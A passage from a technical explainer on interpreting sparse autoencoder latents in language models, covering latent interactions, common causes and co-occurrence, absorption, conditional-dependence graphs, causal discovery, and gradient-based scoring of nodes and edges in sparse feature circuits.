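where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to x, averaged over the region between the intact activation and the ablated ones. H is zero if the later layers act linearly in that region, and then the effects of the latents simply add. The formula also makes co-activation a precondition. If either latent is at zero on a token, ablating it does nothing, so the two have no interaction effect there. But co-activation isn't sufficient, because dᵢᵀ H dⱼ can be zero for a pair that fires together constantly.

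Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much latents interact in practice. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one hook point and ran the language model with 384 random subsets of them, keeping the error term and all other latents fixed. They used 256 of the runs to fit an additive model, which sums the latents' separate effects on the output, then tested its predictions on the other 128. If the later layers were linear over these subsets, the prediction error would be zero. The median error was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task.

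Many of these errors were small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive prediction missed about 2% of the variance in the output. Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations tested, but the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. The intervention was also strong, removing about half of the 16 strongest latents at a time. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, the effects became closer to additive in eight of nine settings.

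Sparse autoencoder latents are closer to separate causes than arbitrary directions are. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum, the additive prediction left 12% of the variance unexplained in the Mistral example. The latents did better than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The additive model did much worse in a steering experiment, where Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published latent directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its answers to 1,400 exam-style questions. The rank correlation was 0.59 without pair terms and 0.78 with them.

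### Products of latents in the decoder

In a standard dictionary, a latent contributes aᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction whatever else is active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, change this by adding products of activations to the decoder. Leaving out a similar term for triples, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is a vector for the pair. The encoder stays the same. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to store a separate vector for each, so PolySAE builds all the pᵢⱼ from a small number of shared directions (64, for example). This adds about 3% to the number of parameters in a dictionary for GPT-2 small.

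Koromilas and colleagues give "Starbucks" as an example. A standard dictionary can represent the name with its own latent, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, just as it would for a text that mentions both separately. PolySAE can represent the name with the product term of the two. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" one of 3, the pair's vector is added to the reconstruction with a weight of 6. Ablating "coffee" removes that vector as well as coffee's own direction, so what an ablation removes depends on which other latents are active. The activation of "star" is still 2 after the ablation.

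In GPT-2 small, the size of a product term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pair fires together, so PolySAE does not just reproduce co-occurrence counts in its weights. The covariance of activations in a standard dictionary had a correlation of 0.82 with those counts, which is unsurprising because both summarize the same joint firings. The low correlation for PolySAE doesn't show that the language model multiplies anything, because the product terms are part of the dictionary and training fits them to reconstruct x.

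About 292,000 pairs had a product term of noticeable size. Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 of them for how well the pair's contexts matched a combination of the two meanings, and 12% scored above 0.9. They also tested whether adding dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two latents' own directions in PolySAE, could steer GPT-2 small toward a combined concept, such as the Keystone pipeline from "canada" and "oil". The target word moved up the model's ranking of next words in 230 of 324 cases and down in 3. This result supports the single directions that PolySAE learns, but it does not test the causal role of the product terms, because the added vector did not include them.

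## Shared causes: firing together without influence

Latents at one hook point can't influence each other, so when two of them fire together more often than chance, the explanation has to lie elsewhere. Most often an earlier variable drives both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a general principle of such explanations in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it for two events A and B that happen together more often than they would if they were independent. If neither causes the other, an earlier event c causes both, and c meets four conditions:

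p(A and B | c) = p(A | c) p(B | c)

p(A and B | not c) = p(A | not c) p(B | not c)

p(A | c) > p(A | not c)

p(B | c) > p(B | not c)

The bar means "given". The first two lines mean that A and B are independent once we know whether c happened, and the last two mean that c makes each of them more likely. Together, the four conditions imply that A and B correlate. A standard example is the barometer, whose mercury falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the barometer is broken so that the mercury can't fall, the storm is just as likely.

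### Two latents and one property of the text

Suppose a property c of the text, such as belonging to a legal contract, holds on 1% of tokens. Latents A and B each fire with probability 0.9 when c holds and 0.001 when it doesn't, independently of each other in both cases. In a million tokens we would expect these counts:

| | Tokens | A fires | B fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c holds | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
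| c does not hold | 990,000 | 990 | 990 | 1 |
| All tokens | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 8,101 |

If A and B were independent over the whole corpus, they would fire together on about 100 tokens. They actually fire together on 81 times as many, and their Jaccard score is 0.68. B fires on 81% of the tokens where A fires and on 0.2% of the others. These counts alone do not show that A causes B to fire.

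Suppose a researcher forces A to zero on every token. B still fires on 9,990 of them, or about 1%, because its activation depends on c and is not computed from A. When A is inactive without intervention, B is unlikely to fire because A's inactivity is evidence that c is absent, but a zero imposed by the researcher is not evidence about c.

The amount by which the joint rate exceeds the chance rate is

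p(A and B) − p(A)p(B) = p(c)(1 − p(c)) × [p(A | c) − p(A | not c)] × [p(B | c) − p(B | not c)]

which comes to 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.899², or 0.008, for this pair. No term on the right stands for an effect of one latent on the other. The excess also disappears when c holds everywhere, as it did for the two code latents in a corpus that contained only code.

Every pair of latents at one hook point has the same common cause, the activation x, so citing x does not distinguish one pair from another. Researchers usually want a cause they can name, such as the topic of the text, but a named cause may account for only part of a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two events with two common causes can remain correlated when only one of those causes is held fixed. For example, if latents A and B both respond to contracts and to capital letters, they will still tend to fire together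 within contracts.

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they began to record several nerve cells at once. Perkel, Gerstein and Moore (1967), in *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes*, developed tests of whether two cells fire independently. Perkel and colleagues also worked on diagnosing the source of any dependence, since one cell may drive the other or a third cell may drive both. The field now has separate names for dependence and influence. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, and effective connectivity as the influence one exerts over the other. In these terms, a co-occurrence graph records functional connectivity, and a circuit graph is meant to record effective connectivity.

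*On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* (2014) explains that functional connectivity is usually much denser than the network of direct connections. If one region drives a second and the second drives a third, all three correlate, even though only two connections exist. Kulkarni and Paninski (2007), in *Common-input models for multiple neural spike-train data*, account for unrecorded cells by adding a hidden term that represents input shared by several recorded cells. Researchers who study a language model can record all of its activations, so their main difficulty is knowing which of the many recorded variables matter.

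### Tokens, split concepts and overlapping directions

The simplest shared cause is the token itself. In the weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found, when a day name has no space before it, one latent responds to the day name and another to the missing space. The surrounding text is also a shared cause, over longer stretches. A latent for legal vocabulary and one for numbered clauses will both be active throughout a contract.

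A single concept can also activate several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, one for tokens that start with "l" and one for tokens that start with "L". This is called feature splitting, and it tends to be more common in larger dictionaries. The two L latents should rarely fire together on one token, but almost any paragraph will activate both. Latents that cover overlapping parts of a concept will also fire together on single tokens. A tight cluster of latents may therefore represent one concept rather than several related ones.

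Some latents fire together because their encoder directions are similar. Suppose two latents have encoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and each fires when its dot product with x exceeds 5. If x is (8, 0), the dot products are 8 and 6.4, so both latents fire, although x lies entirely along the first direction. With a threshold of 7, only the first would fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case with a dartboard. If one region lies inside another, every dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, so geometry alone makes the two hits correlated. The encyclopedia concludes that the common-cause principle must be restricted to events that are distinct from each other. Two latents with nearly parallel encoder directions are not very distinct in this sense, because they fire on overlapping regions of the same space. A researcher can check for this by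 comparing the encoder directions before interpreting an edge.

### Concepts that correlate in the corpus

Two latents can each track a different concept perfectly and still fire together, because the concepts tend to appear together in the text. Suppose two concepts are each present in 20% of sentences, with a correlation of 0.5. Both are then present in 12% of sentences, three times the 4% we would expect by chance. Latents that tracked these concepts perfectly would have a Jaccard score of 0.43, and the score would fall if the same model were run on text in which the concepts were unrelated.

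Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled such correlations directly. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and from the science domain. To make two concepts correlate, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, they added a hidden common cause to the process that generates the data. They trained new dictionaries at increasing levels of correlation but kept the language model fixed (Pythia-70M in one set of experiments and Gemma-2-2b in another), so any change in the dictionaries came from the text used to train them.

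For each concept, Mueller and colleagues looked for the latent whose activation correlated best with the concept's label. Linear probes, which have the advantage of training on the labels, did much better than these latents. Most methods, including the probes, got worse at isolating concepts once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. The sparse shift autoencoder maintained its performance until the correlation reached 1, where the two concepts always appear together and no method can separate them without further assumptions. So a strong correlation in the corpus can affect the nodes of a co-occurrence graph as well as its edges. If nearly all the scientific text in a corpus is positive, the best "science" latent may partly track positive sentiment.

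Most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. When Mueller and colleagues trained probes on a limited number of latents, accuracy kept improving noticeably until the probes used at least 10.

For each concept, they then intervened on the latent with the largest estimated effect on it, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes at the model's last layer to measure all four concepts. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the unrelated ones. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for most of the dictionaries. At 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. Few latents were selective, even though most had seemed to respond to a single concept.

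These side effects were about as large when the correlation in the training text was 0.1 as when it was 0.9, so they do not come mainly from such correlations. They arise in later layers rather than through influence between latents of the dictionary. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the sum of the separate effects explained at least 93% of the variance in the joint effect, so the latents interacted little. Ordinary activations might have smaller side effects, because the experiment used sentences simpler than ordinary text and interventions far outside the normal range. Still, the experiment shows that a latent can correlate with one concept and affect several.

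### One vector, read at several layers

Latents at different layers can influence each other, but they can also correlate because they read the same vector. A vector in the residual stream usually persists across layers, so dictionaries at successive layers may each have a latent for it.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for such latents in GPT-2 small. They used a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream entering each of the 12 layers, ran 10 million tokens through the model, and correlated the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. They call a latent "passed through" if its correlation with a latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. They chose this cutoff by looking at pairs with different correlations and judging whether the two latents had equivalent meanings.

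One chain of passed-through latents responds to "panic" and related words. It has one latent at each layer from 0 to 5, and the correlations between consecutive latents range from 0.96 to 0.99. The first dictionary reads the residual stream before any layer has added to it, so the first latent must be responding to the token's embedding. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no partner above the cutoff in the neighboring layer, and the proportion rose to about 80% in later layers.

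A "panic" latent at layer 4 and another at layer 5 can fire together because of the same vector in the stream, without one causing the other to fire. Suppose the stream at layer 4 contains a vector 10d, written earlier in the model. The layer-4 latent has decoder direction d and an activation of 10. The layer-5 latent's encoder direction has a dot product of 0.9 with d, and its bias is −3. If nothing else in the stream affects its score, the layer-5 latent has an activation of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6.

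If the latents are just readouts of stored activations, the activation vector is their common cause. Changing a latent's stored value from 10 to 0 does not affect layer 5, just as holding a barometer's mercury in place does not change the weather.

The result is different if the researcher has inserted the layer-4 dictionary into the forward pass. Setting the layer-4 latent's activation to zero then removes 10d from the stream, which lowers the layer-5 latent's score to −3, so that latent stops firing. By the definition of causal influence, the layer-4 latent now influences the layer-5 latent.

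Both descriptions are right because they describe different causal graphs. In the original model, the vector affects each latent directly. After the insertion, the vector reaches layer 5 through the layer-4 latent. Both graphs give the same activations in an ordinary run, and in both, removing the vector from the stream at layer 4 would silence the layer-5 latent. They differ only in the effect of setting the layer-4 latent to zero, which deletes the vector after the insertion but only erases a measurement of it in the original model.

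The influence in the second graph is real, but it comes from the same vector moving up a layer. It doesn't mean that the model has computed anything between the two latents. With dictionaries at six layers, the "panic" vector would appear as a chain of six latents, each influencing the next, and with only two it would appear as a single edge.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that ablation will have a large effect. Suppose the layer-4 dictionary splits the vector between two latents, each contributing 5d. If one is ablated, the layer-5 latent still fires, with an activation of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. With a bias of −3 and a JumpReLU threshold, or with more latents sharing the vector, the effect of ablation could be smaller or larger. Balcells and colleagues warn that ablating one latent at a time, as they do, would miss the influence of latents that form an OR gate.

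To test the link between correlation and influence, they ablated the earlier-layer latent in pairs with different levels of similarity, kept the error term fixed, and measured the change in the next layer's latent. The average effect increased with similarity on all four measures they tried, most weakly for the Jaccard score. They describe the measures as at least weak indicators of the true causal effect and call their graph primarily correlational.

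Some of the edges that Balcells and colleagues report look more like computation. They define necessity as the fraction of a later latent's firings on which an earlier latent also fired. A layer-2 latent for mentions of Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two layer-1 latents, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, particularly Estonian ones. They say this resembles an AND gate. But Estonia is a Baltic country and its name is a place name, so the three latents would fire in the same pattern even if each responded only to its own concept in the residual stream. Only intervening on the earlier latents could show whether the model combines them.

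### Absorption: concepts together, latents apart

Concepts that always occur together can also produce latents that never fire together. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, a dictionary with four latents learned one latent per concept.

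Chanin and colleagues then let the second concept occur only when the first did, still in 5% of inputs. Similarly, "the token is *short*" can be true only when "the token starts with S" is true. The result was what they call absorption, in which the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The specific latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions, so it could represent both.

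The concepts now occur together in 5% of inputs, four times the 1.25% expected by chance. Their latents fire on 20% and 5% of inputs, so by chance they would fire together on 1%, but they never do. A co-occurrence graph would have no edge between the latents, and they would appear to be negatively correlated.

The sparsity penalty explains why training leads to this result. Let f and g be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the general and the specific concept, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues consider these directions:

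| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | f − δg | f |
| Specific | g | g + δf |

When both concepts are present, x is f + g. The general latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific latent an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f + g + δf, which equals f + g for every δ. The activations sum to 2 − δ, so absorption lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. With the toy model's frequencies, the average sum of these two activations falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

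The −δg in the general latent's encoder is a subtraction that happens only in the dictionary. The language model may represent both concepts at full strength, even though the subtraction could look like the specific concept suppressing the general latent.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. They asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated the active latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then used a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S" and removed that component from the "short" latent before ablating it. The effect largely disappeared, so the "short" latent had supplied the first-letter information.

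Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. All these tests used first letters, which form an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, and other concepts may overlap less perfectly. In a version of the toy model where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was only partial. The general latent activated at 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1 when its concept appeared alone.

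In another version, the strength of the general concept varied. When both concepts had a strength of 1, the general latent activated at only 0.22, and when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75, the latent did not activate. A graph therefore records the first case as co-activation only if its firing threshold is below 0.22.

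## Conditional dependence: what statistics can remove and what they cannot

When a property of the text makes two latents fire together, the association should vanish among tokens that share the property. This suggests improving the co-occurrence graph by keeping an edge only if its two latents still co-activate when we hold the rest of the dictionary fixed. Several projects from 2026 draw graphs this way. The method removes many indirect edges, but we still can't tell from the remaining edges which latents affect which.

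### Holding a third variable fixed

Two latents A and B are conditionally independent given a variable c if, at each value of c, they fire together only as often as their separate rates at that value predict. Reichenbach's first two conditions require this of a common cause. Partial correlation applies the same idea to correlations. It measures how strongly A and B correlate after we subtract from each whatever a linear function of a third variable D predicts. With r for ordinary correlation, it is

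r(A, B | D) = [r(A, B) − r(A, D) r(B, D)] / √([1 − r(A, D)²][1 − r(B, D)²])

In an example from *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020), two variables have a correlation of 1/3 but a partial correlation of zero, because both depend on a third. If all the variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence. The inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, then gives the whole graph of conditional dependences, because the entry for two variables is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. Latent activations are mostly zero and never negative, so they are far from normal, and for them zero partial correlation is not equivalent to conditional independence.

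In the earlier example, latents A and B both respond to contracts, and holding the property c fixed lowers their correlation from 0.81 to zero. But a researcher usually has no label for c and can only condition on other latents. Suppose a third latent, D, fires on 80% of contract tokens and 0.1% of the others, independently of A and B in both groups. In a million tokens, D is silent on 991,010, of which 2,000 belong to contracts. A and B each fire on 2,789 of the tokens where D is silent, so by chance they would fire together on about 8. They fire together on 1,621, about 200 times as many, because D misses a fifth of the contract tokens and A and B fire together on most of those. The partial correlation given D is still 0.55.

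More latents like D would help. If we had five, each responding to c independently of the rest, A and B would fire together less than four times as often as chance on tokens where none of the five fires. With ten, the excess would almost disappear. *Vine dependence graphs with latent variables as summaries for gene expression data* (2023) describes the general result that when hidden variables drive many observed ones, conditioning on all the other observed variables approaches conditioning on the hidden ones. But this depends on the observed variables having separate errors. If all ten latents failed to fire on the same contracts, such as those in plain language, conditioning on all ten would remove no more of the excess than conditioning on one.

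### Nodewise LASSO graphs

A dictionary of 131,000 latents has more than eight billion pairs, and a researcher can't condition on every combination of the others. LASSO, a form of linear regression, makes the problem manageable by using only a few predictors. For each latent j, it chooses weights β that minimize

Σₜ (aⱼ(t) − Σᵢ βᵢ aᵢ(t))² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

The second term penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. A latent with a non-zero weight helps predict aⱼ even when the regression already uses the other chosen latents. The method is called nodewise because it runs one regression per node.

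A 2026 forum post, *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs*, applies this to a dictionary of 131,000 latents for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using random web text. For each latent, the post selects candidate neighbors by ordinary correlation, then runs LASSO on the candidates. It keeps an edge between two latents only if the regression for each one selects the other. It repeats this on 30 resamples of the data, each with a control that shuffles every latent's activations separately to destroy any relation between latents.

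| Resamples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected by chance | Estimated false-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Almost every edge that appears in only one resample is noise, so repeated resampling is essential. The 302 most stable edges connect 227 latents, 98 of them in one large component. Some of the smaller components are easy to interpret, including one for possessive pronouns, one for forms of "to be" and one for negation. Many of the smallest seem to contain near-duplicate latents with similar directions. The large component is harder to interpret, and some of its communities mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

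The author presents the work as a proof of concept. Since the activations aren't normal, the graph is not a true precision matrix. The first step uses correlation, so the author describes the result as a refinement of the correlation graph. Stability across resamples of one dataset also doesn't show that the latents are faithful to the model. The shuffled control removes the effects of shared causes along with all other dependence between latents. A false-discovery rate of 3.5% therefore means that few of the edges come from sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how many come from a shared cause that the regression failed to hold fixed.

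*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a similar estimator on dictionaries for Gemma models. Neither raw correlations nor similarity between decoder directions explains its graphs well, so conditioning does change which latents appear connected. The paper also compares graphs from general web text and a biology corpus, and finds that they share some but not all of their structure.

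### "Direct" interactions in the Ising model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets. They reduce each latent to sᵢ, which is 1 if the latent fires and −1 if it doesn't, and give each pattern of firing the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for the remaining dependence between i and j. With all other latents held fixed, the odds that i fires are e^(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j fires as when it doesn't. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.

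If every pattern of firing is possible, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when i and j are conditionally independent given all the other latents. A TopK dictionary breaks this assumption because exactly k latents fire on each token. If k − 1 of the other latents fire, exactly one of i and j must fire, so the pair would look mutually exclusive whatever the two latents mean. For their search in a language model, Bhalla and colleagues used a TopK variant that fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

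They call the couplings direct interactions, using "direct" in the statistical sense that the other latents in the model don't account for the association. In the contract example, an Ising model fitted to A and B alone would give them a coupling of 1.9, meaning the odds of one firing are about 2,200 times higher when the other fires. Adding D would lower the coupling but leave it positive, even though A and B have no causal effect on each other.

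Bhalla and colleagues want the couplings for a different purpose, to find groups of latents that jointly represent a concept with a continuous range of values. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for temperatures on a line. Such a shape is called a manifold, and a dictionary can represent it in several ways:

- A few latents can span the whole shape and fire together at every point on it, which gives positive couplings.
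- Each latent can cover its own stretch, so that the latents exclude one another and have negative couplings.
- Many latents can cover overlapping stretches, which gives a mixture of signs.

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign, so mutually exclusive latents can end up together. This is an advantage over a co-occurrence graph, which has no edges between seven latents that each fire on a different day of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, their procedure found groups they already knew about, for temperature, colors and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text.

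The evidence that couplings work better than simpler measures is limited. On nine latents from three manifolds, the couplings separated the groups about as cleanly as conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Most of the dictionaries in the paper had overlapping representations, the hardest kind to untangle, and the paper describes recovering manifolds after training as "possible but unreliable".

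Bhalla and colleagues also hope that the couplings separate latents that represent one concept from latents whose concepts merely appear together in the corpus. Their synthetic test could not show this because it drew the manifolds in each example at random, so it contained no such correlations. If two concepts correlate in the corpus and no other latent accounts for the correlation, their latents will have a coupling too. The paper's causal evidence comes from a separate experiment that did not use the couplings. When Bhalla and colleagues moved a layer-19 activation along the curve for temperature, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "hot" changed smoothly.

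### Hidden causes

Latents at one hook point don't influence each other, so any edge between them that remains after conditioning must have another source.

In graphs that join several layers, one latent can influence another, but hidden causes make this influence hard to recognize. If the dictionary has no latent for some property, the property's vector stays in the error term, where later layers can still read it, and conditioning on the latents does not hold it fixed. Hidden causes can also come from other positions. Suppose attention at layer 4 and again at layer 7 copies information from the heading of a contract. A latent at layer 5 and one at layer 8 can then both respond to the heading without one affecting the other. A vector written at an earlier layer, such as layer 1, may also reach both latents through the residual stream.

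A researcher can record all of these variables, but conditioning on all of them removes the variation needed to measure a correlation. The activation x at a hook point determines every latent there, so none of those latents varies across tokens with the same x. Latents in later layers also stop varying once we fix the residual stream at all positions. If the researcher conditions on too little instead, shared causes remain. An intervention avoids this tradeoff because the researcher can change one latent while its causes stay the same.

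### Common effects and equivalent graphs

Conditioning can also create an association. Suppose A fires on capitalized words and B on words inside quotation marks, each on 10% of tokens and independently. A third latent, D, fires whenever either property is present, which is on 19% of tokens. Where D fires, A and B each fire 53% of the time. If they were still independent there, they would fire together on 28% of these tokens, but they do so on only 5%. This is because when D fires and A doesn't, the word must be in quotation marks, so B has to fire. The partial correlation of A and B given D is −0.9, although their ordinary correlation is zero.

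D is a common effect of the two properties. An ordinary co-occurrence graph would correctly show no association between A and B, but a graph that conditions on D would show a strong negative association that looks like suppression. The first step in the forum post happens to prevent this error because it discards uncorrelated pairs before the regression. Selecting tokens can have the same effect as conditioning on a latent. If a researcher keeps only tokens on which some later latent fires, independent causes of that latent may become associated.

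Causal discovery is the field that tries to infer causal graphs from data, often without interventions. One common approach starts with an edge between every pair of variables, deletes the edge if the two are independent given some set of the others, and then works out which way the remaining arrows can point. The PC algorithm is a well-known example. Even with unlimited data and no hidden causes, the approach can leave arrows undetermined, as three variables are enough to show:

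| Causal graph | A and B overall | A and B with D held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → D → B | Associated | Independent |
| B → D → A | Associated | Independent |
| A ← D → B | Associated | Independent |
| A → D ← B | Independent | Associated |

The first three graphs imply the same independences, and the last implies different ones. The first three can also produce exactly the same data. Under the first, a combination of values has probability p(A) p(D | A) p(B | D), and under the third it has probability p(D) p(A | D) p(B | D). These are equal because p(A) p(D | A) and p(D) p(A | D) are both the joint probability of A and D. Only an intervention can distinguish these three graphs. Forcing A to zero would change D in the first graph but not in the second or third.

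### What layer order adds

In a transformer, the order of computation settles many of these cases. If A is at layer 3, D at layer 5 and B at layer 8, all at the same position, then D cannot affect A and B cannot affect D.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method that uses LASSO to predict the latents of one layer from those of an earlier layer. The model's design fixes the order of the layers, so the method doesn't have to infer the direction of an edge from the data.

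But layer order does not rule out a hidden cause U that comes before both A and D. The graph A ← U → D → B is consistent with that order and implies the same independences among the three recorded latents as A → D → B. Ablating A changes nothing at the later layers in the first graph, but changes D and possibly B in the second. Balcells and colleagues saw both outcomes in their correlation graph of adjacent layers, reporting that the links were "often but not always" causal.

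Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small with 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications, averaging each latent over the tokens of a sentence. One resulting edge runs from a layer-11 latent for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 latent for words ending in "-self". They consider it spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appear in the same sentence. They also call a path from eating at layer 8 to hunger at layer 9 anti-causal, since people usually become hungry before they eat. This objection is weaker because a model need not compute representations of events in the order the events happen, so an "eat" latent could well affect a "hunger" latent in a later layer.

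The method did reasonably well in a test with known answers. On 16 small transformers whose true circuits have 3.3 edges on average, it missed 1.9 edges per circuit and added 0.4 false ones. A leading gradient-based method missed 1.65 and added 0.54. The nodes in this test were the models' own components, not latents. The data also included prompts that researchers had altered to change the models' behavior, which is an intervention on the input, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text. Yin and colleagues do not claim to recover a complete causal graph, and they warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects. They note that causal sufficiency, the assumption that the data include every common cause, holds only approximately because of the residual stream and the error term.

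Even without a hidden cause, regression cannot determine which of two latents affects a later one if the two always fire together with equal strength. Suppose the later latent has an activation of 0.9a₁ − 3, and a₂ equals a₁ on every token in the corpus. Weights of 0.9 and 0, 0 and 0.9, or 0.45 and 0.45 then predict the later latent equally well and have the same LASSO penalty. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for effects on the model's output. More text of the same kind would not help, because it would never contain a case where one latent changes and the other stays the same. A researcher can create that case by setting a₂ to zero and leaving a₁ unchanged.

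## Sparse feature circuits: edges estimated from gradients and interventions

Testing every latent by intervening on it and rerunning the model is expensive. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, about 1,900 latents fire on an average token across 19 hook points, so a seven-token sentence would need roughly 13,000 runs, before counting any edges. Their method, from 2024, replaces nearly all of these runs with estimates from gradients. It produces a sparse feature circuit, a graph of the latents and error terms with the largest estimated effects on some output measure. The steps are:

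1. Insert a dictionary at each hook point, keeping the error terms.
2. Choose an output measure m and a set of texts.
3. Estimate each node's effect on m, average it over the texts, and keep the nodes whose effect is larger than a threshold.
4. Do the same for the edges between those nodes.

### Scoring a node

For subject–verb agreement, the texts come in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m can be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Marks and colleagues call the first text of a pair clean and the second patch. The indirect effect of a node a is

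IE = m(clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(clean)

where a_patch is the node's value on the patch text. Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when we give one latent the activation it has on "The teachers". That latent's indirect effect is 2. The effect is called indirect because changing the noun affects the verb through many nodes, and the intervention lets the change through only one of them. If there is no natural second text, the researcher sets a to zero instead.

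Attribution patching estimates the indirect effect from the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly:

IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. It is exact if m is a linear function of a between the two values, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of a until a reaches 4.5, then stays flat. If a is 10 on the clean text and 0 on the patch text, the true effect is −4.5, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 10 is zero.

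Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten:

IE ≈ (1/10) Σₖ [gradient of m at a_patch + (k/10)(a_clean − a_patch)] × (a_patch − a_clean)

with k running from 0 to 9. In our example, the ten points are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The gradient is 1 at the first five and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−10) = −5, close to the true −4.5.

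When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs, the one-step version was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. The ten-step version was much more accurate there, so they used it in their experiments.

### Scoring an edge

The score of an edge from node u to a later node d estimates how much u affects m through its direct effect on d. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Marks and colleagues compute it as

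score(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, holding intermediate nodes fixed) × (u_patch − u_clean)

Let u and d be latents of the residual stream before and after a layer, and v a latent of that layer's MLP. Suppose one unit of u adds 0.5 to d directly and 2 to v, one unit of v adds 0.3 to d, and one unit of d adds 1.5 to m. If u is 4 on the clean text and 0 on the patch text, the edge from u to d scores 1.5 × 0.5 × (−4) = −3.

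The path through v contributes another 1.5 × 0.3 × 2 × (−4) = −3.6, which is already included in the edges from u to v and from v to d. If v were not held fixed, the direct edge's score would be −6.6, and the path through v would be counted twice.

The 2024 version subtracts the effects that pass through intermediate nodes. In the example, one unit of u has a full effect of 1.1 on d, and subtracting the 0.6 that passes through v leaves 0.5. The two versions agree for Pythia, where a layer's attention and MLP don't affect each other. In Gemma-2-2b, attention feeds the MLP, so a path from u through both would be subtracted twice. Holding the intermediate nodes fixed avoids this double subtraction.

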